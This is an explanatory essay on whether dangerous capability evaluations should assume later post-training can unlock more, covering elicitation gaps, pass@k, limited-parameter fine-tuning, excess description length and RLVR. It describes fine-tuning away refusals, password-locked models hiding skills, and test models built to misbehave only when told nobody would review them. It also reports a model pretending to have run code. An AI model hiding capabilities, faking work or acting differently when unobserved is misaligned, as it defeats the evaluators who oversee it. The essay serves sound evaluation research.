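# Should dangerous capability evaluations assume that post-training can unlock much more?

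## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and what can change after the test?

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help a person cause severe harm, or could cause it without human direction. Typical examples are helping to make a biological weapon and breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators run some of them too. Companies have used low scores to justify release, on the grounds that it matters less who uses a model if it cannot do the dangerous thing. But a score describes the model at the time of the test. The company, or anyone else who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), can continue training it afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much ability later training could add, and their answers affect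 how evaluators test and how much room for error they leave.

### How companies make a model

A large language model goes through two broad stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

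Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an attempt turns out well, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more frequent. The reward can reflect human preferences, or it can come from a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code. Researchers call training with such a program reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate examples produced by a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it can spread abilities to people who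 could never have trained the stronger model.

Post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of human labour. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models. This matters because anyone with the weights can do more post-training on a finished model without repeating the pretraining.

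Some gains need no training. A user can write a better prompt, let the model compute for longer before it answers, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test from that year of how well OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could find and exploit software flaws. The model at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. This shows that a score measures the model and its scaffold together, though one jump on one test, with a model long out of date, is a poor guide to the size of gains today.

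Evaluators therefore try to make a model show the most it can do, using prompting, tools or training. This is called elicitation, and the capability they fail to draw out is called the elicitation gap.

### What the tests measure

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous. The same model can be a small risk when a novice uses it and a large one in a state laboratory, because the state already has the equipment and materials that the novice lacks.

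Evaluators cannot test a model by asking it to cause the harm, so they give it harmless proxy tasks instead. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of their systems, describes how evaluators choose these tasks. They name an unacceptable outcome, list the strategies that could lead to it, and design tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. For example, if the outcome is that an AI system steals the weights of a more powerful one, one strategy is to get into the company's servers, and a proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system from information that the evaluators supply.

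Biology is one of three domains that get most of the attention in this debate. Evaluators ask models hard questions drawn from laboratory work and compare their answers with those of experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline was 21.6%. Such scores measure knowledge, which is only part of what laboratory work requires. CSIS points to a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed multistage work.

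The usual exercise for testing cyber attack capability is capture-the-flag, in which evaluators hide a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. Grading is automatic, but deciding which score should cause concern is harder. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same exercises without AI. A developer can then ask whether the model would raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

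The remaining domain is automated AI research. The worry is that a model could take over the work of building AI and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to oversee. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before deployment on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier testing, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and partly on information from Anthropic.

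### The inability argument and its hidden premise

METR's conclusion about Mythos 5 is a claim of inability, which a developer can use to argue for release. The argument is that a model is safe to release because it could not do the dangerous thing even if someone removed every safeguard. If this is right, the model's safety doesn't depend on filters working. Goemans and colleagues contrast this inability argument with a control argument, in which the model might have the ability but safeguards stop anyone from using it. They describe inability as the simplest and best understood argument available, and observe that developers in 2024 largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out.

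*Safety Cases* breaks the argument into the claims that have to be true for it to work:

- A model that fails the proxy tasks really could not carry out the dangerous strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after evaluators fine-tune it to do them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model stays incapable throughout the period of deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
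- The evaluators are about as good as real adversaries at finding ways to do harm.

A low score shows that the model failed on that occasion, with the help it got. It does not by itself establish any of these claims. To conclude that the model is safe to release, a developer must also assume that nobody will get much more out of it than the evaluators did. That assumption depends mostly on the claim about later modification, which is the hardest to check because it concerns what other people will do.

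Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats evaluators as stand-ins for an adversary, so they must be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities. This is easy for some adversaries. A team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists and is probably more skilled. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep publishing better training methods and scaffolds for years after a model's release. Redwood proposes forecasting those improvements and repeating the tests as they arrive. Retesting assumes that the developer can still act on a bad result, which it can do only while the weights stay on its own servers.

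### Who could train the model further

The developer is the most capable of those who might train a model further after it is tested, because it has the weights, the training data, the programs that grade answers, the staff and the computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers keep fine-tuning their models after release. An evaluation can therefore become outdated without anybody outside the company changing the model. This is also the easiest case to fix, because the developer can test again after each round of training.

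Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. A customer may bring very good data and specialist knowledge, but never holds the weights and can use only the training methods on offer. The company can also screen the data and cut off access. These limits probably prevent customers from achieving some of the possible gain. When METR measured how much its own efforts had improved agents built on GPT-4, it thought considerably larger improvements were likely to be possible, especially with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning interface.

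Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces none of those limits. They can use any method, including ones invented after the test, and keep trying indefinitely. The developer cannot recall the model or watch what people do with it, so Goemans and colleagues say that the safety case for an open model may need more foresight than one for a closed model. Most downloaders are short of nearly all the other resources that went into the model, including the developer's post-training data, graders, large clusters of chips and engineers. How much this hinders them depends on the skill they want from the model.

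Someone who steals closed weights is in a similar position, except that the stolen model may be stronger than any open one and the thief may be a state. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models. A state can also own training data that evaluators have never seen. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities, which would let a state fine-tune a model for cyberattacks better than any evaluator could. Thieves may still lack the developer's training code and know-how, unless they obtained those too, and they cannot openly ask other researchers for help.

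### Three things that "unlocking more" can mean

People who say that post-training could "unlock" a model's dangerous abilities may mean quite different things by it, and which trainers are worth worrying about depends on the meaning.

One thing that can change after the test is whether the model refuses. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests and put filters around them. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. On one set of hazardous requests, an early variant without the outer filters refused 2.1%, an updated variant refused all of them, and a variant with no biological safeguards refused none. Refusal rates can therefore range from 0% to 100% with no change in the underlying model. Once a model's weights are open, fine-tuning can often undo this kind of protection cheaply, according to *Pretraining data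 filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators can account for this by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist without refusing, and by leaving the filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations without the released model's cyber safeguards.

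Post-training can also surface a latent capability, which is a skill the model already has but does not show under ordinary prompting, perhaps because its training has steered it towards a different way of answering. A little fine-tuning might be enough to bring the skill out. If so, evaluators can do that fine-tuning themselves, and a test that includes it should reveal most of what a later trainer would find.

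Capabilities that a model has not yet learned are harder to evaluate because probing cannot reveal them. The evaluator has to ask who could teach them to the model and with what resources. Teaching takes demonstrations or well-designed tasks, experts to write them or check the results, and computing power. AISI offers some evidence that a missing ability is harder to unlock than one the model refuses to use. When developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, restoring the ability often takes significantly more fine-tuning compute than undoing protections added in post-training. However, AISI's own tests on protein models found that filtering worked but did not necessarily last against fine-tuning, so filtering does not guarantee that restoring the ability will take much more compute.

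The distinction matters because of cost. If a dangerous skill is latent, a hobbyist with a downloaded model may be able to elicit it for very little money. If someone has to teach the model the skill, only a few companies and states may be able to do so, at least until a stronger model is available to distil from.

The training method does not show whether post-training taught the model a new skill or drew out a latent one, so telling which takes separate measurements. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour that the model would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

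### The competing answers

Barnett and Thiergart argue most clearly for assuming that a model may be capable of much more than an evaluation shows. They argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited its best performance. Further training, scaffolds and new ways of using the model could each let it succeed at a task it had failed. They narrow the point for human misuse, where evaluators need to worry only about the capabilities people can draw out of the model, not every capability it might have.

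The opposite view is that a sufficiently determined test can come close to the worst case. OpenAI tried to run such a test in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level for biology. Few outsiders could have matched that effort at the time, so the result is informative about most attackers, but less so about methods that came later.

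Others settle on a level of effort and accept some uncertainty about what more effort would unlock. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that evaluators put in as much work as a motivated bad actor would. It treats going beyond that as probably too conservative, but describes the right amount as an open question, since there is always some way to improve a model at a task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats scores as lower bounds and recommends requiring a conservative safety margin between the measured capability and the danger threshold.

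For the strongest models, part of this dispute no longer applies. A developer needs a view about what later training might add only while the model still tests as incapable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a different paper from the one that broke down the argument above, predicted that models would eventually cross the thresholds and that developers would then have to argue from safeguards. This has happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

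Models are closer to the threshold in automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest gain from later training could change the evaluation's conclusion.

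## How can one tell a taught skill from one that was already there?

Suppose a model answers 5% of a set of virology questions correctly before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. The scores would be the same whether fine-tuning taught the model virology or the model already knew it and learned only that these questions call for a short, definite answer.

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart. Each measures how much it takes to get the skill out of the model, whether in attempts, weights changed or bits of information, and treats a small amount as evidence that the skill was already there. None gives a definite yes or no, partly because somebody has to decide what counts as a small amount.

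### Asking the model many times

The simplest check involves no training. An evaluator gives the model the same problem many times and sees whether the model ever solves it. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem would give a noisy answer, since one lucky attempt turns a failure into a success. Evaluators can instead draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a success:

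pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking nothing but failures. If a model makes ten attempts and gets one right, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 126 of those miss the correct one, so pass@5 is 50%. The evaluator then averages over all the problems. (Simply assuming a 10% success rate and computing 1 − 0.9⁵ would give 41%. On average that shortcut comes out too low.)

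The result depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. A model that succeeds on 0.001% of attempts has about a 0.3% chance, and would need roughly 257,000 attempts to reach 92%. An evaluator who allowed 256 attempts would probably conclude that only the first model has the skill, while one who allowed a million would conclude that both do.

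The right limit on the number of attempts depends on whether anyone can pick out the successes. A program can check a million answers to a coding problem with little compute, but a novice with 256 candidate laboratory protocols can't tell which one works, and trying each would take time and materials. A high pass@256 therefore overstates what the novice would get. It is more informative about what someone could get by training the model further. Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers and an occasional success to reward, and a skill that appears once in 100 attempts appears often enough.

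pass@k can also mislead in both directions. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so a high score may reflect no skill at all. In the other direction, a model with a 1% success rate still fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. And a model that refuses a request may fail every attempt at something it knows well. Researchers mostly use pass@k to compare trained models with their own base models, on mathematics and code, where refusals are rare and guessing seldom works.

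### What a model can reach on a budget

If a language model had unlimited attempts, almost no skill would count as absent, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of possible texts. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, published in May 2026, Li and Liu address this by considering only the behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. They call post-training elicitation when it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creation when it adds new behaviours to the accessible support.

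They motivate this with a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any two answers, this means:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (difference in reward) / β

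Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to a problem 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 99%. The log-odds of the correct answer are about −4.6, so it becomes the more common answer once the reward difference divided by β exceeds 4.6. If the correct answer starts at 0.001%, the threshold is 11.5. In theory, then, the threshold is only two and a half times as high for an answer that is 1,000 times rarer. This is why a benchmark score can jump during training even though the model has gained no new behaviour.

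In practice, training may never reinforce the rarer answer, because it can reward only the attempts it samples. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts give about ten successes to reinforce, but at 0.001% they will almost certainly give none. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours in the "tail", which are rare but turn up with enough sampling, from behaviours behind a "barrier", which require the model to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Other behaviours have no support in the base model at all and need new information from outside.

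An invented example shows how a barrier works. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry from the last correct one, the model finishes after an average of about 33 tries at individual steps, even though it is no better at any of them. Li and Liu would put this close to creation, since the method of generating attempts changed. An evaluator worried about misuse might reasonably say that the model already had the skill and lacked a scaffold.

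The disagreement here is mostly about which budget to count, and Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget. For dangerous capabilities, the sensible choice is the likely adversary's budget. Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator, so it provides a definition, but measuring it requires other methods.

If reinforcement learning improves a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does, the extra gain may come only from finding the model's own rare successes. Researchers can test this by collecting those successes with the same grading program and fine-tuning the base model on them. If that closes most of the gap, reinforcement learning probably amplified a skill the base model already had but rarely showed.

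### The smallest change that works

Another approach is to train the model but let the training change only a handful of its weights. So few weights cannot store everything needed to do algebra. If changing them makes the model good at algebra, most of that skill must already have been in the rest of its weights.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies this idea. They trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters (weights) and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scored 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, this would mean scores of up to 50%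 in the first case and 77% in the second.

The result with 100 parameters is more striking than the one with 10,000. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters come to 200 bytes, or about two sentences of text, while 10,000 come to 20 kilobytes, or a few thousand words, which is enough to teach a fair amount. Recovering half the gap was also the best case rather than the typical one. Still, an S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between trained parameters and recovery across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. Donoway and colleagues also picked the parameters at random, so someone who picked them well might need even fewer.

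Later work on mathematics found similar effects, but they depended heavily on the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that changing only 13 parameters made a model much better at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One explanation it offers is that the knowledge was already stored and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. But Alibaba's Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Meta's LLaMA models to reach the same performance. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports gains of up to 8.5 points on a harder mathematics test from training just four parameters of a Qwen model, while the same method barely changed the accuracy of models from other families. A result from one family is therefore poor evidence about what is latent in another.

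How much a model gains from fine-tuning also depends on its size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen models on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models gained little or got worse. All three trained on the same 29 examples, so the difference must come from the models as they were before fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore cannot test a small model and assume that a larger one in the same family is equally hard to improve.

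Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show that no single number defines how small a change must be to count as evidence that a skill was already there. They studied undesirable behaviours rather than dangerous skills. They built five models that each misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five controls that did not misbehave. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples that showed the behaviour openly, and in every pair the model with the hidden behaviour came to show it more than its control did.

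The difference appeared only within a middle range of trainable parameters. With too few, no model learned anything, and with too many, every model learned the behaviour whether or not it was already there. The range also varied. When Kane and colleagues compared all five models on all five behaviours, four models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour from training 5% of parameters. The fifth did not, so the test would have missed its hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished.

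These experiments work because the researchers had behaviours to compare. In a test of an existing Qwen model, they used one behaviour that an earlier search had found (pretending to have run code) and two that it had not (angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs). Training 5% of an adapter, a small set of added weights, raised the pretence to 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill would need similar comparisons, such as a skill of equal difficulty that the model certainly lacks, and those are hard to find.

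Researchers can check whether a test detects existing skills by trying it on a model with a deliberately hidden skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. However, a deliberately locked skill may be easier or harder to recover than one that training never brought out, so success on these models doesn't guarantee success on ordinary models.

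A more general version of the same test measures the change by the length of the computer program needed to make it. Work from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, estimates the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance on mathematical reasoning, translation or following instructions. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, but the program may have to be gigabytes long. Post-training shortens it by several orders of magnitude, often to a few kilobytes. A base model can therefore have a skill that few people could draw out, even though the skill is easy to reach in the version the developer releases. Evaluators who want to know what someone could do with a downloaded model should test the released version as well as the base.

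### Counting the information that training adds

The number of trained weights is only a rough guide to how much a model learned, because most weights store much less information than they could. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct measure. Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of information in the training examples that the model absorbs and can use on new examples.

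The calculation starts with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a correct answer. If the model assigns probability p to that answer, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1 in 32 gives a loss of 5 bits, about 71% gives half a bit, and certainty gives zero.

The loss is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone with the same model. Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Alice has the questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the model's predictions to compress the first answer and sends it. They both train their models on it in exactly the same way. She then compresses the next answer with the slightly improved model, and so on. By the end Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights. The total length of her messages is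 the sum of the losses, each taken just before the model trained on that example:

total message length = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Some of that total taught the model nothing useful. Even the finished model cannot predict new answers perfectly, and its average loss on unseen test examples, L, measures what it still cannot predict. Over n examples, that leftover amounts to n × L. Subtracting it gives the excess:

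EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

So for each example, one takes the loss before training on it, subtracts the final test loss, and adds up the differences.

Suppose two hypothetical models are each trained on 1,000 examples, and both start with a loss of 5 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.5. Model A's loss drops to 0.5 right after the first example, so only that example contributes to its EDL, which is 4.5 bits. Model B's loss falls steadily over the whole set. It averages 2.75 bits, which is 2.25 above the final level, so its EDL is about 2,250 bits. The two models would have the same scores before and after training, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 500, which suggests that training surfaced a skill in model A and taught one to model B.

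A single example can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fair replies. A model may be able to give any of them but have no indication of which kind the task calls for. One example shows which kind is wanted. It carries very little information, but it selects among abilities that took an enormous amount of pretraining to build.

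The way EDL changes with the size of the training set also helps distinguish the two cases. When training surfaces a skill, nearly all the EDL comes from the first examples, so EDL per example falls as researchers add more. Model A's would be 0.45 bits with ten examples and 0.0045 with 1,000. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example may rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model has to see once. A few examples cover only a few concepts, and the model still fails most of the test. As coverage grows, EDL per example rises until most new examples repeat concepts the model has already seen. In their simplified model, the peak comes at about 1.8 examples per concept, or around 180 examples for a task with 100 concepts.

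### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

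That finding would be circular if low EDL were the only evidence that a model already had the skill. The controlled experiments deal with this by changing what the model knows in advance. Donoway and colleagues summarise them in a preview of a companion paper, which appears to be *Bits That Count*. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In one experiment, researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before measuring EDL on the main task. The main task then looked surfaced rather than taught, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

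In another control, they shuffled the answers so that the training examples contained no pattern to learn. EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should if it measures useful learning and not just the amount of training. Together, these controls are good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, at least in models with up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The models that developers now test for dangerous capabilities are much more capable.

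Evaluators who train only an adapter to save money might wrongly conclude that a skill is out of reach when the adapter is too small. In the experiments, adapters began to fall well behind full fine-tuning on taught skills when the model had to absorb more than about one bit per trainable parameter. A skill that takes a million bits to teach would therefore need an adapter with something like a million parameters. For surfaced skills the limit was lower, at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter.

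### Where EDL fails

EDL depends on how the training is done, so no fixed number of bits separates a surfaced skill from a taught one. Suppose a more cautious training setting makes model A take 100 examples, rather than one, to improve from 5 bits to 0.5. Its EDL rises from 4.5 bits to about 225, although its prior knowledge is the same. Training in batches can also raise EDL. If the model processes 32 examples before its first update, all 32 count at the starting loss, and EDL comes to 144 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real feature of learning, since some methods extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise holding the method fixed in comparisons. That works for research but is less reassuring for a safety test, because an attacker may use a better method than the evaluator did.

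Loss is also an imperfect measure of skill. In the experiment with 29 worked solutions, the smaller Qwen models improved their loss on held-out examples while their reasoning scores barely rose or even fell. EDL uses only losses, so it could show learning when the skill an evaluator cares about had not improved. Some of the learning it measures may be of the answer format, which models pick up quickly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of each response that contains the answer.

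Rare skills cause the opposite problem. If 1% of the examples in a broad chemistry test involve a dangerous step, and training cuts the loss on those by 4 bits each, the average improvement is only 0.04 bits per example. An evaluator could easily overlook that change, even if the dangerous step were the only one that mattered. To detect it, they would need a narrow set of examples built around that step.

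Someone has to write those examples, which is probably the largest obstacle in dangerous domains. EDL requires a training set with correct answers and a separate test set of the same kind. These are easy to get for an ordinary task, but for a weapons-related one, experts would have to produce a set of correct answers that is itself hazardous or find a harmless substitute that draws on the same skill. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a method behind many recent gains, which Donoway and colleagues say needs further work.

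There appear to be no published uses of EDL on biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The experiments described here all used ordinary tasks, and a separate study would have to show that the same patterns hold for dangerous ones. Even if they do, an evaluator could compute EDL only after training the model, and could then test the trained model directly. EDL could add an estimate of how little data someone else would need to get the same result. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether it can also predict how good the model would become with more data than the evaluator has.

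## When does post-training take a model beyond its base?

Excess description length does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that researchers argue about most. Since early 2025 they have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model solve problems that its base model could not, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. If RLVR never takes a model beyond its base, an evaluator could roughly estimate the most it would achieve by sampling the base model many times. Otherwise, sampling could miss a good deal of what RLVR can unlock.

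### What a model can learn from its own attempts

Most of the studies below use an RLVR algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, GRPO scores the success about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, then adjusts the weights to make the success more likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

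If the model's success rate on a problem is p and it gets G attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^G

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of earning a reward in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has about a 0.16% chance, so it would need about 625 rounds of 16 attempts to expect one success.

The model's success rate on a problem, p, can change during training, so the model isn't necessarily confined to what it can already do. Practice on problems it can solve may raise p on those it can't, and much of the dispute is about how far that effect goes.

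### The evidence that RLVR only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR training. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME 2024, a hard American competition. They also tested code and visual reasoning. Each model got up to 128 or 1,024 tries at every problem, depending on the benchmark.

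The trained models were ahead with one try, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

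| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became far more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Sampling this base model 256 times would have given an evaluator ample warning of the gain in reliability, since RLVR never brought the model's one-try score close to 69%.

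On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 plus four more. MATH500, an easier benchmark, was an exception to the general pattern. Yue and colleagues tried six RLVR algorithms on it, and all six produced models slightly ahead of the base even at 256 tries (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

A base model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a school math benchmark, the base model solved 25 such problems, and at least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, the same was true for five out of six problems, after they excluded one ambiguous case. This is decent evidence that the base model wasn't just guessing, though six competition problems is a very small sample.

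### The elicitation view

These results fit a view that Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, had already put forward in his early 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. The essay compares a model to a Formula 1 car. The best teams gain more from adjusting the car during the season than from the new chassis they start it with. Lambert argues that post-training likewise extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model, and that there is a lot to extract. His team raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 on its post-training tests without changing most of the pretraining.

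His best evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. One earlier project fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now do far better. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach a model that much mathematics, so it probably knew most of it already.

I think this argument is strong but not conclusive, because the number of problems understates the amount of practice.

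The model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt is a new experience. Programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves started with no example games, and nobody would say that their skill was latent in their initial random weights. Language models differ in a way that favours Lambert. Yue and colleagues point out that pretraining guides what a language model tries, and that attempts far from what it learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

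Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but he claims that eliciting a skill is much more efficient than teaching one, and that it is often safer to assume pretraining exposed the model to the skill. This should not reassure an evaluator, since it implies that large gains can take little effort.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that pass@k overstates base models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

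They applied this stricter measure to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and its RLVR-trained version. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a smaller model judged the reasoning in each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. The base model again caught up by the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed ahead by the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

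Wen and colleagues also explain why a program that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO scores are:

- correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ
- faulty reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

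Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. Attempts with correct reasoning then score about +1.46 on average, and those with faulty reasoning about −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning. But this only makes correct reasoning more common where the model already produces some. That effect is sharpening, which Lambert could fully accept.

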